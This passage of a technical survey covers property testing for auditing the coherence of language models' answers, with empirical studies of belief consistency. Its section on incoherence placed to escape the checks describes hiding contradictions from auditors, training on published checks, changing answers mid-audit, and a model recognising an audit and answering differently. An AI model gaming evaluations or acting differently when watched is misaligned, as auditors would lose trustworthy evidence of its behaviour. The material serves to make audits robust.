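Horn rules change the number of queries the most. When the rules are the model's own, the auditor can start with the statements that the model asserts outright and add, round by round, everything that follows. Within the first hundred rounds, at least one round adds no more than 1 percent of the statements. Removing the rules that lead to those statements would stop the derivation there. So if the rules are at least 2 percent away from being jointly satisfiable, many contradictions must arise within a hundred rounds. The auditor can find one by picking statements at random and tracing back the rules behind them. The number of queries does not depend on N, but it can still be enormous, because a hundred rounds of rules may involve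 more statements than any real network contains. The argument fails when the auditor tests answers against known rules, because true rules cannot be removed.

Parity rules remain hard to test. In October 2025, Fei proved in *Unbounded-width CSPs are Untestable in a Sublinear Number of Queries* that testing any kind of rule with unbounded width requires a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to N. A kind of rule has bounded width if a computer can detect any contradiction by repeatedly comparing groups of statements no larger than some fixed size. Parity rules have unbounded width. Unless P equals NP, so does every kind of rule for which deciding joint satisfiability is NP-hard. Fei asked whether all rules of bounded width can be tested with a number of queries that grows more slowly than N.

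*A One-Sided Sublinear-Query Tester for Bounded-Degree 2SAT* (Yoshida, November 2026) gives a tester for rules that each involve two statements. Such rules contradict each other exactly when, for some statement s, chains of implications lead from s to "not s" and from "not s" back to s. The tester picks a random s and follows many random chains of implications from it. If one chain ends at a statement z and another ends at "not z", the tester reverses the second chain. Since s implies "not z", z implies "not s", and joining this to the first chain shows that s implies "not s". The tester rejects only if it also finds a chain from "not s" back to s, so every rejection comes with a set of rules that contradict each other.

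As in the birthday calculation, a modest number of chains gives many pairs of endpoints. Yoshida proves that about N^(1/2+ν) queries are enough for any fixed ν above zero, apart from logarithmic factors, and that at least √N are necessary. These bounds apply to a tester that may reject rules that are only nearly satisfiable. A tester that had to accept such rules would need more queries. *Lower Bounds on Query Complexity for Testing Bounded-Degree CSPs* (Yoshida, 2010) proves this for parity rules about two statements.

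When the rules are dense, a constant number of queries is enough for every kind of rule. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *A Subsampling Theorem for Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Large Arity*, show that an auditor can sample a set of statements whose size doesn't depend on N and check whether the rules among them can all hold. But they measure distance from satisfiability as the number of rules the model would have to give up, divided by the number of possible groups of statements. For rules about three statements in a network of a million, a distance of 1 percent means giving up about 10^16 rules. A model that accepts twenty rules about each statement has at most 20 million rules, so it could never be that far from satisfiable.

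## When the model is nearly, but not perfectly, coherent

A tester only has to accept belief functions that are perfectly coherent, and a language model with a million answers will probably contradict itself somewhere. The testers described so far may therefore reject a model that an auditor would want to pass. In the two-sided network used to illustrate the square-root tester, the auditor draws 20,000 of a million premises and 20,000 of a million conclusions, and rejects if any check between them fails. Suppose it takes 2,000 changes to make the model's yes-or-no answers coherent. The model is then 0.1 percent from coherence, a tenth of the 1 percent at which the tester must reject. But its answers contain 2,000 disjoint contradictory pairs, and the auditor has a 1 in 2,500 chance of drawing both members of any given pair. The sample contains 0.8 of these pairs on average, so the auditor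 rejects the model at least 55 percent of the time.

### Testing with two thresholds

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004), in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, proposed testers with a lower threshold, epsilon₁, and an upper one, epsilon₂. For coherence, a tolerant tester must do the following with probability at least 2/3:

- accept if the distance from coherence is at most epsilon₁;
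- reject if the distance is at least epsilon₂.

If the model's distance from coherence falls between the two thresholds, the tester may accept or reject. An ordinary tester is the special case in which the lower threshold, epsilon₁, is zero. An auditor might instead set the thresholds at 0.1 percent and 1 percent.

*Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* (Ron, 2025) explains that tolerant testing amounts to estimating distance. An auditor who can estimate the distance to within half the gap between the thresholds can run a tolerant test by accepting when the estimate is below their midpoint. Conversely, an auditor with a tolerant tester can estimate the distance by repeatedly narrowing its possible range. With thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3, acceptance means that the distance is probably below 2/3, and rejection means that it is probably above 1/3. Either result removes a third of the range, and the auditor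 then moves the thresholds to divide what remains into thirds. Ten rounds locate the distance to within one percentage point, if the auditor repeats the test in each round often enough to make errors rare.

Ordinary testers already tolerate slight incoherence. Ron notes that if each query is equally likely to fall on any statement, a tester that makes q queries tolerates a distance on the order of 1/q, because a sample that misses every answer that needs correcting looks exactly like one from a coherent model. With 40,000 queries, the chance of hitting such an answer is at most 1/3 if the distance is below 1 in 120,000, or about 17 answers out of two million. The limit has to be this low because a few statements can cause many failures. If the model accepts 17 premises but denies thousands of conclusions that follow from each, drawing any one of the 17 almost guarantees a failed check, and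 the auditor draws at least one about 29 percent of the time.

### What four failed checks can mean

The auditor can't reliably make the test tolerant by rejecting only models that fail many checks, because models at very different distances from coherence can fail the same number. Suppose each premise in the two-sided network implies slightly more than fifty conclusions, and two models each fail 10,000 checks.

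- The scattered model has 10,000 contradictory pairs that share no statements. The auditor draws each pair with probability 1/2,500 and so expects four failures. The model needs 10,000 corrections, a distance of 0.5 percent.
- The clustered model accepts 200 premises and denies fifty conclusions of each, with no overlap between the fifties. The auditor expects to draw four of these premises and, for each, one of its fifty denied conclusions, which again makes four failures. The model needs 200 corrections, a distance of 0.01 percent.

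If two failures in a sample share a premise, the sample must come from the clustered model, but about a third of samples from that model contain no such pair.

The auditor can tell the two models apart with follow-up queries. For each failed pair, the auditor asks about every other conclusion of the premise and every other premise of the conclusion. Four failed pairs require about 400 extra queries, 1 percent of the original number. The scattered model passes all the extra checks, while the clustered model fails nearly all the checks on the premise's other conclusions.

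The auditor can also turn the follow-up answers into an estimate. For each failed pair in the sample, let a be the number of failed checks that involve its premise, and b the number that involve its conclusion. Then:

upper limit on corrections ≈ 2,500 × sum of 1/a

lower limit on corrections ≈ 2,500 × sum of 1/max(a, b)

The factor of 2,500 scales the sample up to the whole network. The first sum estimates how many premises take part in at least one failure, and the model would be coherent if it answered no to all of them. The lower limit comes from giving every failed check in the network the weight 1/max(a, b). The weights at any one statement add up to at most 1, so one correction can reduce the total weight by at most 1. The number of corrections needed is therefore at least the total weight.

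With four failures, both limits are 10,000 for the scattered model and 200 for the clustered one. An estimate from four failures can easily be off by a factor of two, but that error is small compared with the fiftyfold difference between the models. In more tangled networks, the two limits can be far apart, in which case the auditor learns only a range.

More sophisticated checks can mislead in the same way. Ron describes a tester for a single chain, such as the probabilities that a river will rise above various heights. It picks a height and searches for its probability by repeatedly halving the list, as if the list were in order. The check fails if the search ends at another height. If the probabilities are swapped within each successive pair of heights, half the searches fail and half the answers must change to restore coherence. Half the searches also fail if only the middle height is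 wrong, with a probability lower than all the others, but then only one answer needs correcting.

### Networks where tolerance costs little

The failure rate of the paraphrase test is between one and two times the model's distance from coherence. The upper bound holds because two draws can differ only if at least one of them has an answer other than the most common one in its class. Suppose the auditor wants to accept models at distances up to 0.25 percent and reject them at 1 percent or more. The failure rate is then at most 0.5 percent for models that should be accepted and at least 1 percent for models that should be rejected. If the auditor tests 3,000 pairs and rejects at 22 or more failures, the chance of either error is at most about 5 percent. This takes 6,000 queries, regardless of the number of statements.

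Tolerance also requires few queries on a chain. Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld estimate the distance to within a factor of two, plus a small error, with a number of queries that grows only as a power of log N. Their method uses the link between corrections and disjoint contradictory pairs. In the river example, the lower half of the heights should have the higher half of the probabilities. Each low height with a probability below the median can therefore be paired with a different high height whose probability is above the median, and each such pair is a contradiction. The auditor estimates the number of these pairs by sampling, then repeats this on each half of the chain. Michael Saks and C. Seshadhri later removed the factor of two, according to Ron.

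Tolerant testing is also feasible for some networks with three-statement rules. In the voting example, where each statement says that two people disagree, the answers form a graph with people as points and disagreements as lines. Carenini and Seth (2026), in *Testing Implies Distance Estimation with Polynomial Loss*, prove that for properties of such graphs, estimating the distance takes at most polynomially more queries than ordinary testing. Their estimator minimises the share of answers changed plus twice the probability that the ordinary tester rejects the changed graph. If the changed graph is still far from the property, the second term is at least 4/3, whereas the share of answers changed is never more than 1, so the minimum is close to the true distance. The auditor can approximate this minimum from a small random sample of people. For the voters, ordinary testing takes a constant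 number of queries, so tolerant testing does too.

### Properties that are cheap to test but expensive to test tolerantly

No such conversion works for every property. Fischer and Fortnow, in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, started with the property of being two palindromes placed end to end, which takes at least about √n queries to test. They repeated the string many times and added proofs of proximity, which show that the string has the property and take up a tiny share of the whole input. An ordinary tester compares some copies and spot-checks a proof, which takes a constant number of queries. A tolerant tester must also accept when the string has the property but the proofs are blank, because filling them in would change so little of the input. It therefore has to test the string without a proof, which takes at least n^c queries for some constant c above zero.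 Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications*, raised the tolerant tester's requirement to almost n queries, while the ordinary tester still needs only a constant number.

Their examples are artificial, but implication networks can also show a large gap. The clinic's model, for example, uses n risk factors to select patients for screening. When checks compare patients who differ in one factor, the share that fail is at least the model's distance from coherence divided by n, and at most twice that distance. With 30 factors, a failure rate of 0.1 percent therefore means the distance could be anywhere from 0.05 to 3 percent.

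*Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions* (Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Waingarten, 2019) narrows this range. Its algorithm also estimates the size of certain sets of disjoint failed pairs, and checks whether a pair belongs to such a set by querying the model on the two patients and their neighbours. It accepts models whose distance is below roughly epsilon/√n and rejects those that are epsilon-far, using a number of queries polynomial in n and 1/epsilon. With n = 30 factors and epsilon at 1 percent, it accepts distances up to about 0.18 percent, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

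A score based on how many patients have failed checks would not reliably show how close a model is to coherence. Suppose a model recommends screening whenever a patient has most of the factors, except for random errors in one answer out of 3,000. With 30 factors, each error clashes with about fifteen neighbours, so about one patient in 200 is involved in a failed check. The score can then be as high as it would be for a model much further from coherence.

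Bringing the thresholds closer together can require many more queries, at least for non-adaptive testers. Pallavoor and colleagues prove that if the thresholds differ by a factor of only n^(1/2−κ), for a constant κ between 0 and 1/2, such a tester may need more than 2^(n^κ) queries. The bound holds even if the model leaves some questions unanswered instead of answering them wrongly. But in their hard cases both thresholds shrink as n grows. Chen, De and colleagues (2023) proved an exponential lower bound for fixed thresholds in *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas*.

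As in the lower bound for ordinary testing, hidden conditions sort patients into groups. Here the conditions involve only some of the factors, and the remaining factors determine the answers within each group. In the nearly coherent kind of model, patients with many of the remaining factors get the same answer as patients with few. In the other kind they get opposite answers, and in about half the groups the patients with more factors get the no. Patients in between get answers that do not reveal which kind the model is, but these answers make even the nearly coherent kind slightly incoherent. To tell the two kinds apart, an auditor has to find two patients in the same group who differ in many of the remaining factors, which is very unlikely without knowing which factors define the groups.

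The table gives the query counts for yes-or-no answers and fixed distances, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms.

| Task with n factors | Number of queries | Does the lower bound cover adaptive testers? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | about √n | Yes, almost up to √n |
| Tolerant testing, thresholds a factor of about √n apart | at most polynomial in n | No exponential lower bound applies |
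| Tolerant testing, fixed thresholds | between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n) | No |

The upper limit in the last row comes from having the auditor learn a coherent belief function that fits the model's answers almost as well as possible, then measure how often the model's answers disagree with it. *Agnostic proper learning of monotone functions* (2023) studies this learning task and distance estimation for auditors who have only answers to random statements.

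The exponential lower bound matters only for large n. If we ignore constants, 2^(n^(1/4)) is about 5 for 30 factors and about 1,000 for 10,000 factors. The bound also doesn't apply to an auditor who asks follow-up queries and might learn which factors define the groups. Ron's 2025 survey still gave the 2023 bound only for non-adaptive testers. Adaptivity does help in testing a related property, whether answers depend on at most k factors. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2025) gives an adaptive tolerant tester that needs about 2^(k^(1/3)) queries, while every non-adaptive one needs about 2^(√k). Whether follow-up queries save as much in tests of coherence remains open.

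### Answers that change from one query to the next

Many models generate answers partly at random, so asking about the same statement twice can produce different answers. We can define the model's belief function as its most frequent answer to each statement, where p is the chance that a single answer deviates from it. If p is the same for all statements, the auditor can estimate it by asking about some statements twice, because two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

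Even a small deviation probability p can cause far more failed checks than real contradictions do. The sample from the two-sided network contains about 20,000 linked pairs. If a pair's usual answers are both yes or both no, one deviation can make the check fail, with probability p(1 − p). At p = 1 percent, that could add nearly 200 false failures to the four real ones.

The auditor can ask about each statement k times, with k odd, and take the majority answer. Any particular sequence of answers in which most deviate has probability at most (p(1 − p))^(k/2), and there are 2^(k−1) such sequences. Therefore

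chance that the majority deviates ≤ ½ × (4p(1 − p))^(k/2)

The exact probabilities give the following numbers of repeats.

| Chance that one answer deviates (p) | Repeats that keep deviations below 0.1% of majority answers | Repeats for a 95% chance of no deviation in 40,000 majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 7 |
| 10% | 9 | 23 |
| 30% | 55 | 127 |

A tolerant tester can use the middle column if its lower threshold is well above 0.1 percent, but a tester that rejects at the first failure needs the last column.

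The auditor needs fewer queries if they ask about every statement once and repeat only those in failed checks. At p = 10 percent, both first answers to a contradictory pair are the usual ones 81 percent of the time, so the auditor draws 11 percent more statements to make up for the missed pairs. Asking 23 more times about each statement in a failed check brings the total to at most about 150,000 queries, compared with 920,000 for repeating every statement. The auditor must discard the first answers to the repeated statements, because those statements were chosen for repetition when their first answers clashed.

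When the model's answers are probabilities, the auditor needs a margin as well as repeated answers. If a premise and its conclusion have the same average probability, random variation puts the premise higher about half the time, however many answers the auditor averages. Suppose single answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the auditor counts a failure only when the premise is more than 0.10 higher. If the answers are normally distributed, averaging 11 per statement gives a 95 percent chance of no false failures in 20,000 checks. A margin of 0.05 requires 42 answers per statement.

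These calculations assume that the deviations are independent, so each repeat needs a fresh session that doesn't include the model's earlier answers. They also assume that one answer is clearly more frequent. If the model answers yes about half the time, more repeats will not produce a stable majority, and it is better for the auditor to treat the share of yes answers as a probability.

Repeats cannot remove a systematic error. If the question about life on Earth is so awkward that the model usually misreads it, 23 repeats will only confirm the wrong answer. Varying the wording can help. Suppose different wordings shift a probability with a standard deviation of 0.08, and answers to the same wording vary by 0.05. Twenty answers to one wording leave an error of about 0.08, while one answer to each of twenty wordings leaves about 0.02. But averaging hides disagreement between the wordings,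 which is itself incoherence. The auditor should therefore average over wordings only to find out what the model believes about the underlying claim. If users will rely on the answer to whichever wording they choose, the auditor should treat each wording as a separate statement.

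## Incoherence placed to escape the checks

A developer who wants to pass an audit could leave contradictions where the auditor is unlikely to look, and training could have the same effect without anyone intending it. A tester's guarantee covers both cases because it holds for every belief function, even one designed by an opponent who knows the tester's full method, as long as the opponent fixed the answers before the auditor drew the checks at random.

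The guarantee rests on four premises:

- Nobody who settles the answers can predict the draw.
- The answers stay the same throughout the audit.
- The auditor's list contains every statement that the result is supposed to cover.
- The distance from coherence gives each statement the weight it has for the people who rely on the result.

When all of these conditions hold, carefully placed incoherence can increase the number of queries a tester needs, but it can't evade a tester that makes that many. If any condition fails, a model can pass the checks while being far from coherent.

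### The worst place to hide contradictions

Fischer and colleagues proved their lower bound for implication networks with an explicit construction that uses induced matchings to hide incoherence from the checks. A matching here is a set of implications, no two of which share a statement. It is induced if the network has no other implications between those statements.

Suppose the premises are "Ann and Bob danced together", "Bob and Carol danced together" and "Ann and Carol danced together", and the conclusions are "Ann danced", "Bob danced" and "Carol danced". Each premise implies two conclusions, and the six implications split into three induced matchings of two implications each. One matching pairs "Ann and Bob danced together" with "Ann danced", and "Bob and Carol danced together" with "Carol danced". It is induced because the first premise doesn't imply that Carol danced, and the second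 doesn't imply that Ann did.

To hide contradictions in a large network of this kind, the opponent picks one of its induced matchings at random. Every premise outside the matching gets the answer no, and every conclusion outside it gets yes, so no implication that involves an outside statement can fail. For each implication in the matching, the opponent tosses a coin and fills in the two answers in one of these ways:

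- For a coherent model, the premise and conclusion get the same answer, both yes or both no.
- For an incoherent model, they get opposite answers, and the check fails if the premise has the yes.

About half of the checks in the matching fail in the incoherent model, but any single answer in the matching is a fair coin toss in both models. An auditor who never queries both ends of an implication in the chosen matching therefore sees the same distribution of answers from both models and can only guess which one is being audited.

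A set of q queries contains at most q²/4 pairs of a premise and a conclusion, and each implication belongs to only one matching. If the network has m matchings, the chance that the queries include both the premise and conclusion of an implication in the chosen matching is at most q²/(4m). With 10,000 matchings, an auditor who makes 40 queries has at most a 4 percent chance of including such a pair, and needs at least 142 queries for a 50 percent chance.

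This argument concerns belief functions drawn at random, but a tester's guarantee must hold for each belief function separately. Yao's principle connects the two. Fixing a randomized tester's coin tosses in advance makes it deterministic, so a randomized tester amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones. If every deterministic tester with q queries gives the wrong verdict on more than a third of the opponent's draws, then every randomized tester with q queries is also wrong more than a third of the time on average. Each must therefore be wrong that often on at least one belief function, which breaks the guarantee. To prove a lower bound, it is enough to find one distribution on which every deterministic tester errs this often. Fischer and colleagues show that with far fewer than √m queries, every deterministic non-adaptive tester errs on nearly 7/16 of the draws or more.

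An adaptive auditor can do better against this placement. A premise that gets a yes must belong to the chosen matching, so each yes rules out every matching that doesn't contain that premise. In the networks that Fischer and colleagues construct, each matching uses about a third of the premises. If the matchings overlap roughly as random sets would, about nine yes answers narrow 10,000 matchings to one, and the auditor can then query that matching's implications directly.

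Packing many large induced matchings into one network is difficult because no implication from one matching may link two statements in another. Fischer and colleagues label every statement with a list of n whole numbers. Each matching has its own set T of n/3 positions, and it links a premise to the conclusion whose numbers are lower by 2 at the positions in T and the same elsewhere. To keep the matching induced, they add up the numbers at the positions in T and sort the statements by this sum into bands of width n/3, colored blue, red and white in rotation. The matching uses only blue premises and red conclusions. Its own implications lower the sum by 2n/3, exactly two bands, so they lead from blue across white to red. Any two of these sets T share at most n/7 positions, so an implication from another matching lowers the sum by at most 2n/7, which is too little to cross the white band's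 width of n/3.

These networks are far larger than any real one. By the count in the proof, the number of statements needed for a network with 10,000 such matchings has more than 5,000 digits. The theorem is about growth and doesn't show that a developer could hide contradictions this way among a million yes-or-no answers.

Graded answers give the opponent more room. Yoshida needs only positive matchings, which are sets of implications that some graded belief function can break while it obeys all the others. He labels each statement with a list of whole numbers x and one further number z. The matching for a shift a links the premise (x, z) to the conclusion (x + a, z + |a|²), where |a|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. For each a, he gives a belief function in which the premise of an implication from the matching for shift b exceeds its conclusion by

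1/2 − |b − a|²

Since the shifts are whole numbers, this is positive only if b equals a, and every other check passes by a margin. Ignoring constants, a network with a million statements on each side can contain about 10,000 of these matchings. Contradictions among graded answers can therefore be hidden in networks of realistic size, at least in those designed for the purpose. The square-root tester keeps its guarantee even in these networks, so an auditor who can run it doesn't have to guess where the contradictions are.

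### Checks that the developer has seen

A model can pass every check in a published set while its other answers remain incoherent. Suppose a million statements form 500,000 separate implications, and the model fails 10,000 of them, so its distance from coherence is 1 percent. A published set of 3,000 random checks includes about 60 of the failures. The developer trains the model until those 60 pass and changes nothing else, so the model now passes all 3,000 checks. Passing 3,000 fresh random checks would show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, but this model's rate is still almost 2 percent. An auditor who draws 299 new random checks has a more than 99 percent chance of finding a failure.

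Training on the published checks may also have improved the other answers, but the auditor needs new checks to find out. The same problem arises if the developer can guess the seed of the auditor's random number generator, or if the auditor reports the failures, the developer repairs them, and the auditor then reruns the same checks.

An auditor can make the testing method public. *Online versus Offline Adversaries in Property Testing* (Kelman, Linder and Raskhodnikova, 2024) cites a result by Goldreich and Sheffet that any tester needs only a number of random bits proportional to log N if it makes a constant factor more queries. An auditor could therefore publish a list of prepared batches, whose length grows only as a power of N, and later pick one at random. For any epsilon-far belief function, at least two thirds of the batches lead to rejection. Knowing the list doesn't help the developer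 unless they also know which batch the auditor will pick, or make the model's answers nearly coherent.

### Statements missing from the list

The guarantee covers only the statements that the auditor listed. If the list is in English, for example, a model could be coherent on all of it and still contradict itself in French. Suppose an audit weighted by use shows that the model is less than 1 percent from coherence on the listed statements, but 5 percent of users' questions concern unlisted statements. In the worst case all of the answers to those questions need changing, so the distance over everything users ask could be almost 6 percent.

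The model can also contradict itself on two listed statements without failing any check if the auditor doesn't know that one implies the other. Each true rule added to the network leaves fewer coherent belief functions, so an incomplete network can make the model look closer to coherence than it is, but never farther.

### Topics that are rare on the list but common in use

Suppose children's doses account for 0.1 percent of the listed statements but 20 percent of what users ask. An auditor who draws 299 checks uniformly has about a 74 percent chance of drawing none on this topic, and would then miss the problem even if the model would fail every check on it. If the auditor draws from users' questions instead, 14 draws have a 95 percent chance of including the topic, and 299 would almost certainly include it.

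Uniform distance is the wrong measure here, so more uniform checks wouldn't solve the problem. If the topic consists of contradictory pairs of equally popular statements, correcting one answer in each pair restores coherence. This changes 0.05 percent of the listed answers but 10 percent of the answers that users receive. Under the uniform measure, a tester with epsilon set to 1 percent may accept this model without error.

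The auditor can instead weight each statement by how often users ask about it when measuring distance from coherence, even without knowing those frequencies. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) gives a tester for yes-or-no answers that works under any distribution. The auditor samples statements from actual use, asks the model about them, and rejects if any two answers contradict each other. On any implication network, a number of samples proportional to √N/epsilon is enough.

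The proof starts from a two-sided network. For each premise that the model accepts, let p be its share of use, and let q be the total share of the conclusions that follow from it but that the model denies. We can settle every conflict over the premise by switching it to no, which changes a share p of the answers, or by switching all those conclusions to yes, which changes a share q. If the model is epsilon-far from coherent, the smaller of p and q, summed over all accepted premises, must be at least epsilon. Otherwise, making the smaller repair for each premise would make the model coherent while changing less than epsilon of its answers.

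Now suppose each accepted premise had only the smaller of the two shares. The chance of drawing it along with a conclusion that contradicts it would be at least the chance of drawing it twice. The auditor can therefore expect to find a contradiction once the sample is large enough to make such repeats likely. About a fraction epsilon of the draws land on these premises. There are at most N of them, so by the birthday calculation repeats become likely once about √N draws have landed on them.

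Ignoring constants, this tester needs about 100,000 draws for a million statements and an epsilon of 1 percent, while the square-root tester needs 10,000 queries under the uniform distribution. This tester needs more because 1 percent of the weight can be spread over almost a million premises when use is uneven. When every statement counts equally, that 1 percent belongs to 10,000 statements, so repeats among them appear early. Some of the 100,000 draws will repeat popular statements, however, and these repeats need no new query.

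Blais and colleagues also give a bound that suits narrow networks. With it, the same procedure needs a number of draws at most proportional to width × log(1/epsilon)/epsilon. Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 2,300 draws for questions about the heights of five rivers with epsilon at 1 percent, regardless of how many heights there are or which ones users ask about most.

### Answers that change during the audit

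Everything above assumes that the model's answers don't depend on what the auditor has already asked. Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma (2021) dropped this assumption in *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures*. In their setting, an opponent can erase the answers to a fixed number of statements after each query, so later queries about those statements get no reply. The opponent knows the tester's method and past queries, but not the tester's future coin tosses. One of their motivating examples is a fraud suspect who must answer each request from investigators but can destroy related evidence afterwards.

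If the opponent can erase one answer after every query, an auditor can't test graded answers on a chain of implications, no matter how many queries the auditor makes. The proof can use the probabilities that a river will rise above various heights, with neighboring heights grouped into pairs. Each pair has two grades of its own, such as 0.61 and 0.62, and grades in different pairs never conflict.

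| Grade for the higher height | Grade for the lower height | Chance in a coherent model | Chance in an incoherent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.61 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0.62 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0.61 | 0 | 1/3 |

The incoherent model has about a third of its pairs in the wrong order, so about a sixth of its answers must change to make it coherent. In both models, the higher height in a pair gets 0.61 with probability 2/3, and the lower height gets 0.62 with probability 2/3. The models differ only in how the two answers in a pair are combined, and the auditor never sees both because the opponent erases the answer for one height whenever the auditor queries the other.

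A tester can still check yes-or-no answers on a chain with a number of queries proportional to 1/epsilon, because the contradictions lie between two large groups of answers and the opponent can't erase a whole group one answer at a time. Kalemaj and colleagues extend this result to models that use few grades compared with the length of the chain. For whole percentages and an epsilon of 1 percent, the chain must have more than about a million heights, even ignoring constant factors, so the extension offers little help with realistic questions.

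Kelman and colleagues point out an even simpler case that becomes untestable. If each statement has exactly one paraphrase, the opponent can erase the paraphrase's answer as soon as the auditor queries the original, so no number of queries can test whether paraphrases get the same answer. They also prove that any property that is testable with fixed answers becomes testable against this opponent if the object being tested contains enough copies of itself and the opponent doesn't erase too many answers per query. For an auditor, this means having many wordings of each statement and choosing among them at random.

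The auditor also needs much more randomness. A tester with no randomness fails because, after its first query, the opponent can erase the answer to each later query in advance. More generally, Kelman and colleagues show that if r random bits are enough to withstand one erasure per query, then r queries are enough to test the same property when answers are fixed. So a property that takes 10,000 queries to test with fixed answers takes at least 10,000 random bits here. Choosing from a published list of batches therefore no longer works, because the opponent could recognise the batch from its first few questions and prepare for the rest.

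*Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues, 2023) shows how slowly the opponent must erase answers for a chain of n graded answers to become testable again. It also covers an opponent who changes answers instead of erasing them, which is closer to what a language model might do.

| What the opponent can do | Whether a long chain of graded answers is testable |
|---|---|
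| Change one answer after every query | No |
| Change answers at a steady rate below one per query | Yes |
| Save up changes, at an average rate well above epsilon per query | No |
| Save up changes, at an average rate well below epsilon per query | Yes |
| Change answers only after each pair of queries | Yes, even with a number of changes almost proportional to n |

At a steady rate of 0.9, the opponent makes no change after one query in every ten, and the auditor knows which one. The auditor can use that query and the next to compare two answers before the opponent can interfere. The number of queries needed is proportional to log(epsilon × n)/(epsilon × (1 − rate)), so it increases as the rate approaches one.

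An opponent who can save up changes is much more dangerous. Only a fraction of about 2 × epsilon of the auditor's queries hit a contradictory pair for the first time, and the opponent can save the changes for those queries. With epsilon at 1 percent, the threshold is therefore on the order of one change per hundred queries.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' tester compares heights that are a power of two apart, choosing the distance and position at random. Once the opponent sees the first height of a pair, only about log(epsilon × n) distances are possible, so changing one well-chosen answer has a fair chance of spoiling the check. Before that, any particular height has only a 2/n chance of being in the next pair, so most changes don't affect the check. Getting both answers together makes such a large difference because the opponent can't change an answer between the two queries.

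A language model can adapt its answers in this way only if it has some record of the earlier questions. In a single conversation, the preceding text provides that record, and each question can affect every later answer. If the auditor asks each question in a separate session without shared memory, the model's answer may still vary at random, but it can't depend on the auditor's other questions. The model's most frequent answer to each question therefore stays fixed, and the earlier guarantees apply to those answers. The guarantees don't cover how consistent the model is when a user asks related questions together, which has to be measured separately.

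Separate sessions don't constrain the company that runs the model, which may see all the questions and could update the model partway through the audit. The auditor also needs assurance that the same version answers every query and that no one alters its replies. Even then, if a model recognises the audit and answers differently during it, no audit based only on its answers can bound its behavior outside the audit.

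## What has been measured in language models

The testing theorems assume a fixed belief function, but researchers who measure coherence must first extract one from a language model. Some ask the model to write down a probability, some use the probability it assigns to the word "yes", and others decode its internal activity. These methods can give different results for the same model, which makes figures from different studies hard to compare.

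### Whether the answers form a belief function

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four demanding conditions for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The conditions apply to a representation inside the model, which researchers can read with a probe, a small separate program that decodes the model's internal activity. The readings need to be accurate only on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. To be coherent, they must stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. Uniformity requires that one way of decoding work across subjects.

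The evidence is mixed. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, with an accuracy above 80 percent on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal pattern for truth can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which counts against a uniform representation of truth. Researchers can test whether a model uses the supposed truth signal by altering it and seeing whether the model's answers get worse, but no comprehensive test across subjects and tasks exists yet.

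For the testing theorems to apply, an auditor needs only a fixed answer to each statement, whether or not that answer expresses a belief. Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not match any "true" belief. The practical concern is how much an answer depends on anything other than the statement.

Some models give nearly the same answers when asked again in a fresh session. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the same forecasting questions five times, and 95 percent of its answers were identical all five times. If all the answers are equally variable, a single answer has about a 1 percent chance of deviating. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, sent every request twice to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Only 39 percent of the repeated answers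 matched exactly, but the average difference was 0.012.

Answers are less stable within a single conversation. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), models answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. A model's own answers contain no new information about the world, so if it gives option A a probability of 0.6 now, its probability after one more answer should still be 0.6 on average. The models' probabilities at first drifted in violation of this rule, then stabilized after enough repetitions. They stabilized sooner when the prompt included seed answers.

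Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether models keep to their beliefs as a conversation gets longer. They used multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that poor performance on the task could not be mistaken for inconsistency. Further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent, but these models also made more logical errors. Increasing model size alone did not improve consistency.

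A user's doubts can also move an answer. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) asked twelve open-weight models whether statements were true, then challenged each answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced". They had already scored each belief's stability by using a probe to measure how often the belief survived when the model first read another statement that it did not reject. Among beliefs of equal initial strength, the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36.

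The way a researcher obtains a model's probabilities can matter more than any of this. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on pairs of statements of the form "the label is X" and "the label is not X", whose probabilities should sum to 1. When they used the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word, the sum averaged 0.74. When they asked the model to write the probabilities down, the sum averaged 1.05. The same network therefore has at least two belief functions, which are incoherent in opposite directions. The written probabilities took only eight distinct values, and 70 percent of them were either 0.05 or 0.95.

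Asking each question in a separate session, with fixed wording and a fixed way of reading the answer, therefore comes reasonably close to the belief function that theorists assume. But that function describes the model together with the prompt and the way of reading the answer, so a result for one combination may not hold for another.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

Fluri and colleagues tried their consistency checks on two language models and on chess engines. For the language models, they wrote or collected 380 questions about future events, asked each variant of a question several times, and took the median answer. The table shows how often the two models' answers contained what the researchers counted as a strong violation.

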